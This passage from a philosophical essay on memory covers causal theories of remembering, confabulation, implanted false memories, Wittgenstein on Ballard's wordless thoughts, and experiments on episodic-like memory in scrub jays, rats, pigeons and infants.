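She may *believe that she remembers* the fall, which is a belief about herself and is true only if she does remember it. People who seem to remember an event usually believe that they remember it, but the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget described an exception. He could clearly picture a man trying to snatch him from his pram in Paris while his nurse fought the man off. When Piaget was about fifteen, the nurse confessed that she had made the story up. He could still picture the attack after he stopped believing that it had happened.

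Finally, she may *assert* that she remembers. Her claim is sincere if she believes it, and true if she does remember what she says she remembers. What she says about the past may be false even if her memory is accurate. Shoemaker (1970) notes that someone can remember a person perfectly well and be wrong about who it was. If the woman says "I remember Mr Hall pulling me out", but the man who pulled her out only looked like Mr Hall, she may still be remembering her rescuer's face accurately.

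People judge whether they are remembering partly by what an apparent memory is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, memories of real experiences tend to be more detailed than memories of imagined ones, and to include less about the mental work that produced them. But a novelist may picture an invented kitchen more vividly than the one she grew up with. Many philosophers think that a real memory, unlike imagination, is caused by the original experience, but nobody can check by introspection whether an apparent memory was caused that way.

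### What remembering requires

Norman Malcolm, whose dog barked up the wrong tree, also defined what it is to remember a fact. McClung (1972), in *Malcolm and Zemach on the Definition of Memory*, explains that Malcolm took memory to be retained knowledge. On his definition, a person B remembers from a time *t* that something is so if three things are true:

1. B knows it now.
2. B knew it at *t*.
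3. If B had not known it at *t*, B would not know it now.

The philosopher Eddy Zemach objected with the case of Sam, who finds some gold, tells his wife and then forgets about it. Twenty years later she tells him about it, and nothing comes back to him. Sam now knows about the gold, as he did twenty years ago. If he hadn't known about it then, he couldn't have told his wife, and she couldn't have told him. The definition seems to imply that he remembers the gold, although he obviously doesn't.

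McClung replies that Malcolm had already excluded such cases, because he required that the person has not learned the fact over again. This reply works for Sam's case, but less well for another of Zemach's examples, in which someone learns a fact and then comes across it many times. McClung argues that nobody can learn again what they already know, so this person must have forgotten it in between. But a man can know all his life that his grandfather was a baker, and hear it again every Christmas. If he had not known it at ten, he would have learned it at eleven. The third condition is then false, although he has remembered the fact since he was ten.

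C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher tried to solve such problems by looking at what causes what. Sutton and Windhorst (2009), in *Extended and Constructive Remembering*, set out the three conditions from their paper "Remembering" (1966), which also cover events and sensations. Applied to the woman and the canal, they are:

1. She now represents the fall, accurately enough.
2. She experienced the fall herself. (For something public, such as a car accident, she must have observed it. For something private, such as an itch, it must have been hers.)
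3. Her experience of the fall was operative in producing a state in her, or a series of states, that was finally operative in producing her present representation.

Martin and Deutscher call a cause "operative" if it helped to bring something about, even if something else would otherwise have done so. This definition covers the baker's grandson, who remembers because of what he learned at ten, regardless of what he would otherwise have learned at eleven.

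Martin and Deutscher use the case of a man called Kent to show that the third condition still needs tightening. Kent is in an accident and describes it to Gray. A second accident then wipes out Kent's memory of the first. Gray repeats the description to him, and Kent can now describe the first accident again. He was there, his account is accurate, and his experience helped to cause it through Gray, but he doesn't remember the accident. Martin and Deutscher therefore say that Kent would remember it only if the experience had left a state in him that still had an effect when Gray prompted him. That state must also be a "structural analogue" of what he experienced, so that differences in the state correspond to differences in the event, much as the groove in a gramophone record corresponds to the music. Philosophers call such a state a *memory trace*, and they disagree about what traces are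 like.

A causal chain that stays inside one body is neither sufficient nor necessary for memory. Martin and Deutscher imagine a student who burns chemistry formulae into his palm with a hot needle and feels the marks during an examination. He remembers only what he wrote on his palm. They also imagine creatures who get a metal box at birth and can remember nothing when separated from it. When connected, they remember as people do, without consulting the box.

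None of the conditions mentions words or belief. A person can represent a past event by describing it, but Sutton and Windhorst stress that Martin and Deutscher also counted painting it, having an image of it, and going through a sequence of swimming strokes.

### The painter who thinks he is imagining

Martin and Deutscher deliberately did not make belief a requirement for remembering, and they defended this with the example of a painter who is asked for an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard, with a house of a particular shape and colour and people in particular clothes, and believes he is making it all up. His parents recognise it as a farm he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher held that he is remembering the farm even though he doesn't believe he ever saw it, because nothing else would explain why the picture is so like it.

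How good this explanation is depends on how closely the picture matches. Suppose ten details match, and each had an independent one-in-five chance of matching by luck. The chance that all ten would match one particular farm is 1 in 5¹⁰, or about 1 in 9.8 million. But his parents would have been just as amazed by a match with any other place he had visited. If they could have recognised 10,000 scenes, the chance of a lucky match with at least one of them rises to about 1 in 1,000. The true chance would be higher, because farmyards resemble one another and the details are therefore not independent. To make a lucky match less likely, the parents need unusual details, such as a blue door on the pigsty.

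In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had unconsciously copied the tune of an earlier hit, "He's So Fine", when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". If the court was right, he had retained the tune but sincerely believed he was composing a new one. Psychologists call this *cryptomnesia*.

Not everyone accepts that the painter remembers. Debus (2010), in *Accounting for Epistemic Relevance*, argues that people must be disposed to take a genuine memory into account when they form judgements about the past. The painter ignores his picture when he thinks about his childhood, and he would presumably say no if asked whether he had ever seen a blue door on a pigsty. The Stanford entry suggests the reply that he is remembering, but not *episodically*, because he has no sense of going back to an earlier experience.

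Debus's condition may not settle the case, because it requires only a disposition to use what was retained. Suppose the painter's mother says "That's the farm at Easter", and he suddenly recalls the smell of the yard and being afraid of the geese. He seems to have had the disposition all along and only needed a hint. Her verdict is more convincing if no hint brings anything back and he accepts the story only because his parents tell it, but Martin and Deutscher's story does not include those details.

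Another reason to doubt that he remembers the farm is that he may not represent it, as their first condition requires. Suppose the pigsty door was blue and he had painted it red. Someone trying to remember the farm would have made a mistake, but the painter was only trying to make a good picture, so he would have made no mistake by his own standards. He also doesn't use the picture to stand for the farm, which a representation requires. One could answer that the state in his brain represents the farm even if he doesn't use the painting that way. But then something in him must treat that state as information about the farm, and nothing in the story suggests this until somebody gives him a hint.

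Malcolm's definition does not clearly decide the matter either. By that definition, the painter does not remember *that* there was a farm with a blue pigsty door, because he does not know that there was one. But Malcolm was defining memory for facts, and the painter might remember how the farm looked without remembering any fact about it. In *Relationism about memory*, Noordhof, citing Martin and Deutscher, calls it debatable whether even memories with the same kind of content as beliefs are always beliefs.

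These disagreements are partly about how to use the word "remember". All sides can accept that detailed information from a single experience could last for decades and guide a painter's work while he believed nothing about where it came from. Zemach suggested that a person who remembers must also believe that their knowledge comes from the past. This requirement would exclude the painter, as well as any animal or infant that cannot think about its own knowledge. Memory would then depend on much the same ability that Davidson thought all belief required.

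### Memory without a claim, and claims without memory

If memories and memory-claims can come apart, there are four possible combinations:

| | Claims to remember the event | Does not claim to remember it |
|---|---|---|
| **Remembers the event** | A witness who saw a crash, retained what she saw, and says so | The painter, if he remembers; perhaps Claparède's patient |
| **Does not remember the event** | A patient who confabulates; a volunteer with an implanted memory | Kent, if he says he only knows about the accident from Gray |

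The table covers only one event and one kind of memory. Kent has no episodic memory of the accident, but he may well remember the fact that it happened, and he can remember Gray telling him.

#### The patient and the pin

In 1911, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described a 47-year-old patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B1, often after years of heavy drinking. She forgot new events within minutes and did not recognise the doctors she saw every day. Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked her as they shook hands. She soon forgot the pain, but when he reached for her hand again, she pulled it away. When he asked why, she said that she surely had a right to withdraw her hand. When he pressed her, she said that people sometimes hide pins in their hands, but she never recognised this idea as a memory.

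Claparède's patient had clearly retained something from the handshake, but it is less clear that she remembered the handshake itself. She might just have acquired an aversion to outstretched hands, like the woman's uneasiness near water. Her remark about pins suggests that she had also retained a fact, or at least a suspicion, without knowing where she got it. Neither an aversion nor a retained fact is a memory of a particular event. The painter's picture matches one farm in many details, whereas the patient would have behaved the same way if a different doctor had pricked her on a different day. If she had avoided only Claparède, and only his right hand, there would be more reason to think that she had retained the event, though it would still be hard to tell such a memory from a more specific aversion.

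#### Confabulation

People who *confabulate* fill gaps in their memory with stories they believe. Confabulation is common in Korsakoff's syndrome, and healthy people do it too. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, reports that most definitions describe it as a false memory produced without intent to deceive. He objects that some confabulations are partly true, and one could even be wholly true by accident.

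A patient who remembers nothing of the previous evening might still say, when asked about it, that he remembers having dinner with his brother, as he did on most Fridays before he became ill. If his brother did take him out to dinner, what he says about the evening is true. He also believes it, and his old habit gives him some reason to. But he would have said the same if he had spent the evening alone in the ward. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) similarly notes that someone might describe their own past accurately by accident or by relying on incidental information.

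Bernecker concludes that confabulations differ from memories in their causal history. In a genuine memory, what a person seems to remember depends on how they represented the event at the time. The patient's story does not depend on his experience of that dinner, so he is confabulating, even though the dinner took place. This dependence has to be judged by what actually produced the account, as in Martin and Deutscher's notion of an operative cause, and not simply by what the person would have said without the memory. A woman who remembers her wedding might have a husband who would have told her every detail if she had forgotten it. She still remembers the wedding, even though she would have given the same account either way.

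Other philosophers define confabulation as ill-grounded memory, a memory that the person is not justified in trusting. Bernecker replies that genuine memories can be ill-grounded and confabulations well-grounded. For example, a doctor might mistakenly tell a patient that all her memories from one summer are delusions. If she has good reason to trust the doctor, she may no longer be justified in believing that she swam in a lake that summer, but she still remembers swimming in it.

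Kourken Michaelian rejects the causal condition. According to the Stanford entry, he takes remembering to be a way of imagining the past that succeeds if the process is reliable and the result is accurate, even if it draws on no experience of the event. He can still say that the patient confabulates, because guessing from habit is an unreliable way to find out about a particular evening. The two views disagree when the guess is reliable. Suppose the man has dined with his brother every Friday for thirty years, has no memory trace of last Friday, and vividly pictures a dinner that matches what happened. Michaelian's view seems to imply that he remembers the dinner. That is hard to accept, because someone who says "I remember last Friday" normally means more than that he can reconstruct it correctly.

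A genuine memory can be partly wrong. People who have seen part of a scene often remember seeing slightly more of it than they did. The philosopher Sarah Robins distinguishes *misremembering* from *confabulating*. Someone who misremembers retains information from an event but represents it inaccurately, while someone who confabulates gives an inaccurate account and has retained nothing from the event. A witness who saw a blue car hit a cyclist and describes the car as green is misremembering. Her claim to remember the crash can still be true, although she is wrong about the colour.

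#### An implanted memory

For "The Formation of False Memories" (1995), the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tried to produce false memories in 24 healthy adults aged 18 to 53. A relative of each participant supplied three true stories about the participant's childhood. Loftus and Pickrell added a false one, in which the participant got lost in a shopping mall or a similar place at about age five, cried, and was rescued by an elderly person. The relative supplied plausible details for the false one and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in this way.

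Participants read all four stories in a booklet and wrote down what they remembered about each, or that they did not remember it. Two interviews followed over the next few weeks. Participants reported remembering 49 of the 72 true events (68%). Seven of the 24 participants (29%) reported remembering the false event, fully or in part, in the booklet, and six (25%) still did in the interviews. Participants used more words to describe the true events, an average of about 138 compared with 50 for the false one, and rated their memories of the true events as clearer. At the end, the experimenters told participants that one of the events was false and asked them to guess which. Nineteen chose correctly, and five chose a true event.

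These figures give a rough idea of how much a memory-claim is worth in such a setting. Suppose an event is as likely to be true as false before the participant says anything. If they then say that they remember it, the probability that it happened rises to

0.68 / (0.68 + 0.29) ≈ 0.70

This is better than a coin toss, but not by much. The figure doesn't apply to memory-claims in general, because relatives and psychologists rarely work together to mislead people. The sample was small, and the study counted partial memories. A relative might also have forgotten a time when the child really did get lost. However, a preregistered replication with 123 participants, published in 2023, found a false-memory rate of 35%, so the result does not seem to have been a fluke.

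The experiment shows that a person can sincerely claim to remember something because of what other people have said. It does not show that everyone who made such a claim had the full experience of seeming to remember, since some may have accepted the story and worked out what must have happened. An interviewer who records only "Yes, I remember" cannot always tell the difference.

### Ballard's question about the world

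The psychologist William James used Melville Ballard's recollections in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to show that thought is possible without language. Ballard, who taught at the national college for deaf students in Washington, had lost his hearing in infancy and did not start school until he was nearly eleven. He recalled that when he was eight or nine, while riding with his father on business, he began to ask himself how the world came into being. Once, passing a huge old stump, he wondered whether the first man could have risen out of it. He dismissed the idea because the stump was only what remained of a tree, which must itself have grown out of the ground like the little trees nearby.

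James inferred that the kind of imagery someone thinks in makes little difference, and that a deaf person could think as rationally in visual and tactile images as other people do in words. If Ballard's account is accurate, it is evidence against the medium claim, because an eight-year-old worked through an objection to his own theory without English. It is weaker evidence against the possession claim than it seems, because Ballard may have had a simple language. He had exchanged thoughts with his parents and brothers in what he called natural signs or pantomime, which makes him a homesigner in modern terms.

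Ballard wrote his account decades later, as an educated adult. He claimed to remember a thought, and such a claim could go wrong in more ways than a claim to remember an event. He might never have thought about the origin of things as a child, and confabulated the memory after years of lessons about the Creation. He might have looked at the stump with a vague sense of puzzlement, and later described this as a question about the origin of mankind. Or he might have had the thought he described, and put it into words once he had learned them.

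In section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) quotes Ballard's sentence about the rides and wants to ask him whether he is sure that this "is the correct translation of your wordless thought into words". He then asks why this question comes up here, when otherwise it does not seem to exist. If a hearing woman says "On the bus I was wondering where I had left my keys", nobody asks her whether she has translated her thought correctly, even if she said nothing to herself on the bus. She could have said the same words at the time if someone had asked, but Ballard could not have, so there is nothing he would have said on the ride to compare with what he wrote as a man.

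Stephens (2001) argues in *The Philosophical Psychology of William James and Ludwig Wittgenstein* that Wittgenstein misreads James on several crucial issues. In this case, Wittgenstein at least omits Ballard's gestures, which might have expressed some of what Ballard was thinking, though he mentions that Ballard could not yet speak.

#### Three ways to read Wittgenstein

On one reading, Wittgenstein thinks that Ballard's claim makes no sense. Two sections later, he remarks that we say people talk to themselves only if they can talk in the ordinary sense. In section 348, he finds something wrong with the statement that some deaf people who have learned only gestures talk to themselves inwardly in a vocal language, although the sentence seems to be good English. "He asked himself how the world came into being" may have the same problem when said of a child with no way to ask it. This reading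 also fits his remark about the dog that cannot expect its master the day after tomorrow. But he does not call Ballard's statement meaningless, and the comparison with the gesturers is not exact, because Ballard does not claim to have talked to himself in English before he knew any.

Wittgenstein seems to question more than our ability to check Ballard's memory. If he thought that Ballard might well be right and we merely couldn't check, as the words "Are you sure?" suggest, it should be easy for him to say that Ballard's memory might be deceiving him. Yet he writes that he does not even know whether he should say that. In section 352 he also criticises the idea that an image must either be in someone's mind or not, as though God could see the answer even when we can't. In his view, this idea gives us a picture without showing how to apply it. Someone who thinks of Ballard's childhood question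 as a hidden fact, which was simply there or not, seems to rely on the same picture.

On the reading closest to the text, Ballard's recollections are a curious phenomenon from which nothing yet follows about his past. Wittgenstein calls them "a queer memory phenomenon" and says that he does not know what conclusions to draw from them. In the next section he describes the words in which he expresses a memory as his "memory-reaction". This suggests that when Ballard learned to write, he found himself inclined to say that he had asked a certain question, rather than finding English words to match a stored wordless thought. That inclination is a fact about the adult and does not by itself show what he was thinking as a child.

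This is a reasonable warning about memory-claims on their own, but it doesn't rule out that something else could make the connection. Wittgenstein himself allows, in section 335, that it is sometimes more or less appropriate to say that a person already has a thought and is looking for the words to express it.

#### What could support Ballard's claim

Ballard's own account includes a better-supported case. During a series of thunderclaps while the family was making hay, Ballard, who could feel the shocks, asked one of his brothers where they came from. The brother pointed to the sky and made a zigzag movement with his finger. If this happened, Ballard asked about the cause of something before he learned English, and his brother understood him well enough to answer. The brother could have confirmed the story. The claim about the world would be much more credible if someone had similarly testified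 that the boy pointed to trees, animals and people and asked where the first ones came from.

The content of the recollections could offer some support. Ballard remembered seeing a map of the two hemispheres and concluding that the earth was two huge discs lying side by side. A teacher is unlikely to have told him this, so he probably did not get it from his later education. The same might be true of the man who rose from a stump. This evidence is modest, because adults are also good at inventing mistakes a child would make.

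Showing that Ballard's memory was generally accurate would help less. If he correctly described the horse, the route and the weather on ten of these rides, that would be a good reason to trust his descriptions of the rides. But people can remember accurately what they saw and still read later ideas into what they thought at the time.

Researchers could test whether people translate remembered wordless thoughts correctly by studying children who have had little access to language. They might design a toy that lights up, so that different guesses about what makes it work lead to different actions, and film a child trying to find out. A child who thinks the colour of a block matters will try every red one, while a child who thinks its weight matters will pick the blocks up and compare them. Years later, after the child has learned a language, the researchers could ask what the child had been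 thinking, without showing the film. If the children's answers regularly matched the guesses their actions had revealed, and did so more often than answers from people who had seen only the toy, that would be evidence that the children had retained wordless thoughts and put them correctly into words. This test would be hard to apply to thoughts about the origin of the world, because it is hard to say what an eight-year-old on a horse-drawn cart could do, short of gesturing to his father, to show that he was wondering about that.

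## Whether remembering an event requires language

Hardly anyone denies that animals and infants retain skills, habits and associations without words. The dispute is about episodic memory, that is, whether a creature with no language could remember a particular event, such as the first time it pressed a lever. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will usually press it again the next day. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines asking the rat why. It might answer that the lever brings food, yet have no memory of ever having pressed it.

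Part of the disagreement is about what makes a memory episodic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several proposals. The psychologist Endel Tulving at first characterised episodic memory by its content, as memory for what happened, where and when. Other theorists add that the person must understand how the event relates to the present memory, for instance that it happened earlier or that it caused the memory. Tulving later gave most weight to what remembering is like. An animal's behaviour could show that it has kept track of what, where and when. Understanding that something lies in the past seems to require more sophisticated concepts, which animals and young children may lack, and animals can't report what remembering is like.

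### Theories that tie event memory to language

The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire stated the most direct version in *Thought and Action* (1959). He held that it makes no sense to say an animal remembers the order of past events, because animals have no concept of order, or any other concept. A dog that once fell downstairs may be wary of the stairs, but it is hard to see how it could show that it remembers falling before dinner rather than after, which a person can do by saying "before". This is a possession claim about one kind of content. It resembles Wittgenstein's remark about the dog and the day after tomorrow, and is open to the same reply, that somebody may find behaviour that does reveal a memory for order.

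The psychologists Katherine Nelson and Robyn Fivush (2004) proposed that children develop autobiographical memory gradually during the preschool years, largely by talking about the past with adults. A father might ask, "Who did we see at the zoo? And what did the monkey do then?" From many such conversations, a child learns to put events in order, say why they mattered, and notice that other people remember them differently. Autobiographical memory, in this sense, includes knowledge of whole periods of one's life as well as single episodes. Nelson and Fivush do not deny that younger children remember particular events.

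Children whose parents ask many detailed questions about the past tend to give fuller accounts of it later. Elaine Reese and Rhiannon Newcombe (2007) trained mothers of toddlers to reminisce in this way, and the children's accounts became richer, so the link is not only due to talkative parents having talkative children. However, the children may have remembered more or become better at telling stories.

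In "The Roots of Remembering" (2018), Daniel Hutto and Anco Peeters reject the idea that the brain stores contents and later retrieves them. They argue that the simplest kinds of remembering re-enact an earlier experience without representing the past in a way that could be true or false. They think people become capable of recollection that can be true or false only by learning to tell and follow stories about what people did, and that a creature outside all such practices could not have it. Their case rests largely on their general view that content that can be true or false begins with public practices. Anyone who thinks a jay can be wrong about where its food is has a reason to doubt that view.

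Johannes Mahr and Gergely Csibra propose in "Why Do We Remember?" (2018) that episodic memory supports people's claims to have witnessed an event. Suppose two brothers disagree about whether their father promised his boat to the younger one. The younger brother's word counts for more if he can say that he was in the kitchen and heard the promise. In their account, episodic memory represents the event and also marks the person's belief about it as coming from their own experience, so the person can tell when they are entitled to insist.

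This proposal is a claim about function, not a possession, medium or acquisition claim, so a child who grew up without language might still inherit the ability. It does imply that animals with nothing to argue about lacked one reason to evolve it, but they could have had others, such as finding food. Felipe De Brigard and Bryce Gessell (2018) replied to the proposal in "Why episodic memory may not be for communication". The wider question remains unsettled, and De Brigard (2023) notes in *Memory and Remembering* that philosophers disagree even about whether memory's function is to remember.

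None of these theories says that people remember events *in* words, and some cases make that idea unattractive. Clive Wearing, an English musician, lost his hippocampus, a brain structure important for episodic memory, to a viral infection. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) reports that he can talk with people, play the organ and conduct a choir, but forgets events within seconds. Language is therefore not enough for episodic memory. Laplane's patient is more relevant to whether language is necessary. She later described standing in the supermarket while the word "sugar" meant nothing to her, so she had apparently formed a memory of those minutes without much working language. But she had regained her words by the time she told anyone about it.

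### Jays that remember what they hid

Scrub jays hide food and dig it up later. They prefer wax worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson (1998) used this to test whether the birds remember what they hid, where, and how long ago.

In the test, a jay hid either peanuts or worms in one side of a sand-filled tray. After 120 hours it hid the other food in the other side, and four hours later it came back to search. The worms had then been in the sand for four hours if the bird had hidden peanuts first, or 124 hours if it had hidden worms first. Every tray looked different, so the birds could not rely on habits from earlier trials. Before the search, the experimenters removed all the food and replaced the sand so that the birds could not search by sight or smell.

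In training, three groups of jays had learned different things about worms. For one group, the worms rotted during the long wait. For the second, the experimenters always replaced the worms with fresh ones. For the third, the worms were gone after the wait, as if another bird had stolen them. The table gives the percentage of birds that searched the worm side first.

| What the birds had learned about old worms | Worms hidden 4 hours ago | Worms hidden 124 hours ago |
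|---|---|---|
| They rot | 80% | 0% |
| They stay fresh | 100% | 100% |
| They disappear | 100% | 71% |

Only five jays in the group that knew about rotting hid both foods in the test. If each had picked a side at random, all five would have gone to the peanuts about 3% of the time (1 in 32). The jays in the group with fresh worms still went to the worm side after 124 hours, which suggests that the others did not choose peanuts simply because they had forgotten where the worms were.

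A jay that has only two sides to search and avoids one has to try the other, whether or not it remembers what is there. Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke (2025), in *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays*, therefore added two trays in which the birds had never hidden anything. Eleven jays began the study, but most would not cooperate, and only four completed both tests. After four hours, all four went first to the worm tray, which had a 1 in 256 chance of happening by luck. After 76 hours, one went first to the nuts, one to the worms, and two to the unused trays. Four more jays completed only the 76-hour test, and three of the eight who took it went first to the nuts, about as many as would be expected from guessing.

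Worsfold and colleagues think their results support the earlier findings, because over the whole search the birds visited the nut tray most often after the long wait. But that pattern could easily have arisen by chance. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis had suggested that the memory of a favourite food's location might just fade, and the birds' first choices after 76 hours are consistent with that.

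A different experiment provides better evidence against fading. *Why might animals remember?* reports that jays can also learn to look for worms after a long wait but not a short one. A fading memory would not make a bird keener to search as time passes. The same review describes jays that found some of their food had decayed at an unexpected rate and then changed their predictions about other food of that kind, so they could not have decided where to search when they hid it.

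Clayton and Dickinson called the jays' memory "episodic-like" because behaviour alone could not show whether the birds consciously relive anything. Zentall doubts that memory for what, where and when is the right thing to look for. He might vividly remember meeting someone without recalling when or where. He knows that representatives signed the Declaration of Independence in Philadelphia on July 4, 1776, but he does not remember the event. A jay could likewise know, as a fact about its surroundings, that there are five-day-old worms on the left without remembering an event.

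### Asking an animal an unexpected question

Another problem is that trained animals know a test is coming. Wenyi Zhou and Jonathon Crystal (2009) let rats find chocolate in one arm of a maze and returned them to the maze about two minutes later. For some rats, the chocolate reappeared in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones, and for others this was reversed. The rats went back to the chocolate arm more often in sessions when the chocolate was due to reappear. Because the wait was always the same, they could not have judged whether it was due from how fresh the memory felt. But a rat could have decided while eating the chocolate that it would come back, and remembered only that plan during the test.

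Zentall compares this with asking students what they had for dinner last night. A student who says "pizza, because it was Monday" may be relying on a rule, while one who has to think back, and also recalls who was at the table, is remembering the meal. The question tests memory of the meal because people rarely expect it and so rarely memorise an answer. An experimenter who wants to ask an animal such a question first has to teach it a way to answer.

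In one of Zentall's experiments, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green light if they had not. Separately, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. The experimenters then unexpectedly showed the red and green lights after the lines. The pigeons chose correctly more than 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the experimenters also reversed the outcomes, so that food followed the horizontal lines, the birds were right more than 80% of the time. So they were reporting what had just happened, not what usually followed the lines. Zentall suggests that the surprise made the outcome more memorable.

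Zhou, Andrea Hohmann and Crystal (2012) tested rats in a similar way, as Crystal describes in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory*. They used a maze with eight arms around a central hub. In three of the arms, rats learned to report whether they had just found food. A rat entered one arm, found six pellets or none, and then earned a reward by turning left in one case and right in the other. The rats only foraged in the other five arms and did not have to report whether they had found food there.

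Then the doors to the two reporting arms were open when a rat returned to the hub from foraging. Ten rats each took this test once after finding food and once after finding none, and they chose the correct arm about as often as they had in training. A rat that had kept no record of the foraging should have turned left or right at random.

The experimenters next numbed part of the hippocampus in 15 rats before the foraging began. The rats did worse on the unexpected question, but not in reporting trials where they found no food and could choose their turn at once. This makes it less likely that they were answering from the taste left in their mouths, which numbing the hippocampus should not have affected.

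Still, the interval between foraging and answering was very short. *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory* argues that most experiments of this kind, including this one, cannot show that the animal used long-term memory. The rat may also not have needed to remember foraging at all. After months of practice, finding food might have triggered "turn left" wherever the rat was.

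Later work from Crystal's laboratory addresses both concerns. Rats sniffed between four and eleven scented lids, one at a time, and learned to choose the scent that had come third from last. They could not tell which scent this would be until the list ended. The experimenters then put scented lids over the food in a foraging maze, where the rats had never encountered such lids, and afterwards tested the rats on the third-last scent. The rats chose correctly even after 15 minutes. In *Replay of incidentally encoded novel odors in the rat*, Sheridan, Bonner and Crystal (2024) repeated this with seven rats and entirely new scents, in case the familiar scents had prompted the rats to prepare for a test, and the rats again succeeded.

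The same seven rats had taken part in the earlier study, so the question was probably less unexpected than before. However, Sheridan and colleagues also describe a control from that study in which rats smelled one list of scents in the usual place and then a second list somewhere new. The rats then had to choose between the third-last scents of the two lists, and they chose the one from the usual place. If they had automatically prepared for a test whenever they met a scented lid, they should have chosen the more recent one.

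These rats respond to the order of past events, so they seem to do what Hampshire said it was senseless to attribute to an animal. He could reply that they respond to something correlated with order, such as how fresh each scent's memory trace is. But the wrong choice was sometimes fresher than the right one and sometimes less fresh, so picking the fresher scent would not work. Nor would looking for one particular degree of freshness work both immediately and after 15 minutes. More complicated rules remain possible, but they are harder to distinguish from remembering the order.

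### Keeping up to date without thinking about the past

In "Thinking in and about time", Christoph Hoerl and Teresa McCormack (2019) propose that the jays do not think about the past at all. They distinguish two systems for dealing with time. A *temporal updating system* keeps a model of how things are now and changes it as new information arrives. A *temporal reasoning system* represents events as happening at different times. They argue that human adults have both systems, that animals have only the updating system, and that young children start with only that.

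A jay with only an updating system might record "worms on the left" when it hides them and start a timer. Once the timer has run for long enough, the record changes to "nothing worth eating on the left", and the jay searches on the right. Hiding the worms affects what the jay does later, but the jay never represents the hiding. The jays that changed their expectations about decay need a slightly more complicated system, perhaps one that records "old worms on the left" and leaves open whether old worms are edible. That record still describes the present, because age is a property the worms have now.

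The rats are harder to explain in this way. The lids have gone and the list is over, so whether a scent came third from last is not, in any useful sense, a fact about how things are now. Hoerl and McCormack could say that each scent leaves a mark in the rat that shows its position in the list, and that the rat responds to the mark. But any memory has to work through something present in the animal now, so the question is whether the rat uses the mark to represent an earlier event.

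Davies and Clayton describe findings that different cells in a rat's hippocampus fire at different places as it runs through a maze, and that these cells may fire again in the same order when it pauses. This is close to what Martin and Deutscher meant by a structural analogue, a trace whose parts correspond to parts of the event. But such sequences can also represent places the rat is about to visit, so they do not show by themselves that the rat takes its earlier run to be in the past.

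A system that simply updates its model should make a predictable mistake when it learns of events out of order. Suppose a keeper in green always puts worms into a box, and a keeper in red always takes them out. A jay first finds evidence that the red keeper has been, and later finds evidence that the green keeper came before the red one, so the box must be empty. The updating system would treat the green keeper's visit as the latest change and expect worms. If a jay reliably avoided the box, it would be hard to deny that it represented the order of two past events.

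Four-year-olds often fail tests of roughly this kind by McCormack and Hoerl, even though they talk fluently and use words such as "yesterday", if not always correctly. Language is evidently not enough for this kind of reasoning, so an animal's failure would not show that it failed for lack of language. Hoerl and McCormack's account distinguishes thinking about the past from keeping a picture of the present up to date, and it could be right even if learning to think about the past doesn't require language.

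### Tulving's requirement of awareness

In his later work, Tulving held that episodic memory requires *autonoetic* awareness, the awareness of having been there oneself, so even a perfect record of an event would not be enough. He doubted that any animal other than humans has this awareness. On this view, a jay could know everything about the worms it hid without remembering hiding them, much as a man who visited the CN Tower as a child might know about the visit only from his parents.

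This requirement concerns awareness rather than language. Language seems essential to it because, as Davies and Clayton point out, the evidence that people consciously relive events consists mostly of what they say, and nobody has found a generally accepted nonverbal sign of consciousness. An animal's failure to report a memory is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks this awareness, since it may remember an event without being able to say so.

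One could also deny that episodic memory requires the feeling that a memory is one's own. Stanley Klein and Shaun Nichols (2012) described a man, R.B., who after an accident could recall events from his life but said that the memories did not feel like his own. His report is the only evidence that the feeling was missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michaelian uses such cases to argue that the feeling is not strictly necessary for episodic memory. Klein disagrees, because he counts a memory as episodic only if it has the feeling. Both can accept that R.B. retained detailed information from particular events in his life, and that may be what matters when asking whether a wordless creature could do the same.

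Tulving proposed a test that needs no language. In an Estonian children's story, a girl dreams of a party where she can't eat the chocolate pudding because she has no spoon. The next night she goes to bed holding one. Tulving suggested that an animal that prepared like this for a need it did not yet have would show the kind of awareness he had in mind. Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) kept jays overnight in compartments where they either got breakfast in the morning or did not. When the jays unexpectedly got food to hide one evening, they hid more of it where there would be no breakfast.

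That result is striking, but it is about planning for the future, which seems to be poor evidence of reliving anything. A bird might plan for a hungry morning knowing only that one compartment has no breakfast. The girl with the spoon could do the same if she knew that the parties in her dreams have no spoons.

### What infants retain

Adults can rarely recall anything from before they were about three, a gap that psychologists call infantile amnesia. Even if infants need language to form memories of events, that cannot be the whole explanation, because rats and mice, which never learn to talk, also forget what they learn in infancy much faster than what they learn as adults.

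In "Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants" (2025), Tristan Yates and colleagues looked for the beginnings of such memories in the brain. They scanned 26 awake infants, aged about four months to two years, while showing them photographs they had not seen before. Soon afterwards, they showed each infant one of these photographs next to a new one of the same kind. An infant who looked longer at the old photograph had presumably recognised it. The hippocampus had been more active when infants first saw the photographs that they later looked at for longer. This link was clearest in infants over a year old.

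So the hippocampus seems to help record individual experiences by about the age of one, when most children can say only a few words. This makes it more likely that infantile amnesia occurs because children later lose their memories or can't retrieve them than because they never recorded any. But recognising a photograph after a short delay does not require remembering the occasion of seeing it. An adult can find a face familiar with no idea where she saw it. The experiment is therefore good evidence against the claim that retaining particular experiences requires having a language, but weaker evidence about episodic memory in the fuller sense of remembering the occasion itself.

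### Memories from before the words

Gabrielle Simcock and Harlene Hayne (2002) asked whether children can describe an event in words they learned after it. They visited children aged 27, 33 and 39 months with a "Magic Shrinking Machine". A child pulled a lever, dropped a toy into the top and turned a handle, and a smaller version of the toy came out of a door. Parents recorded which of the relevant words their child could already say.

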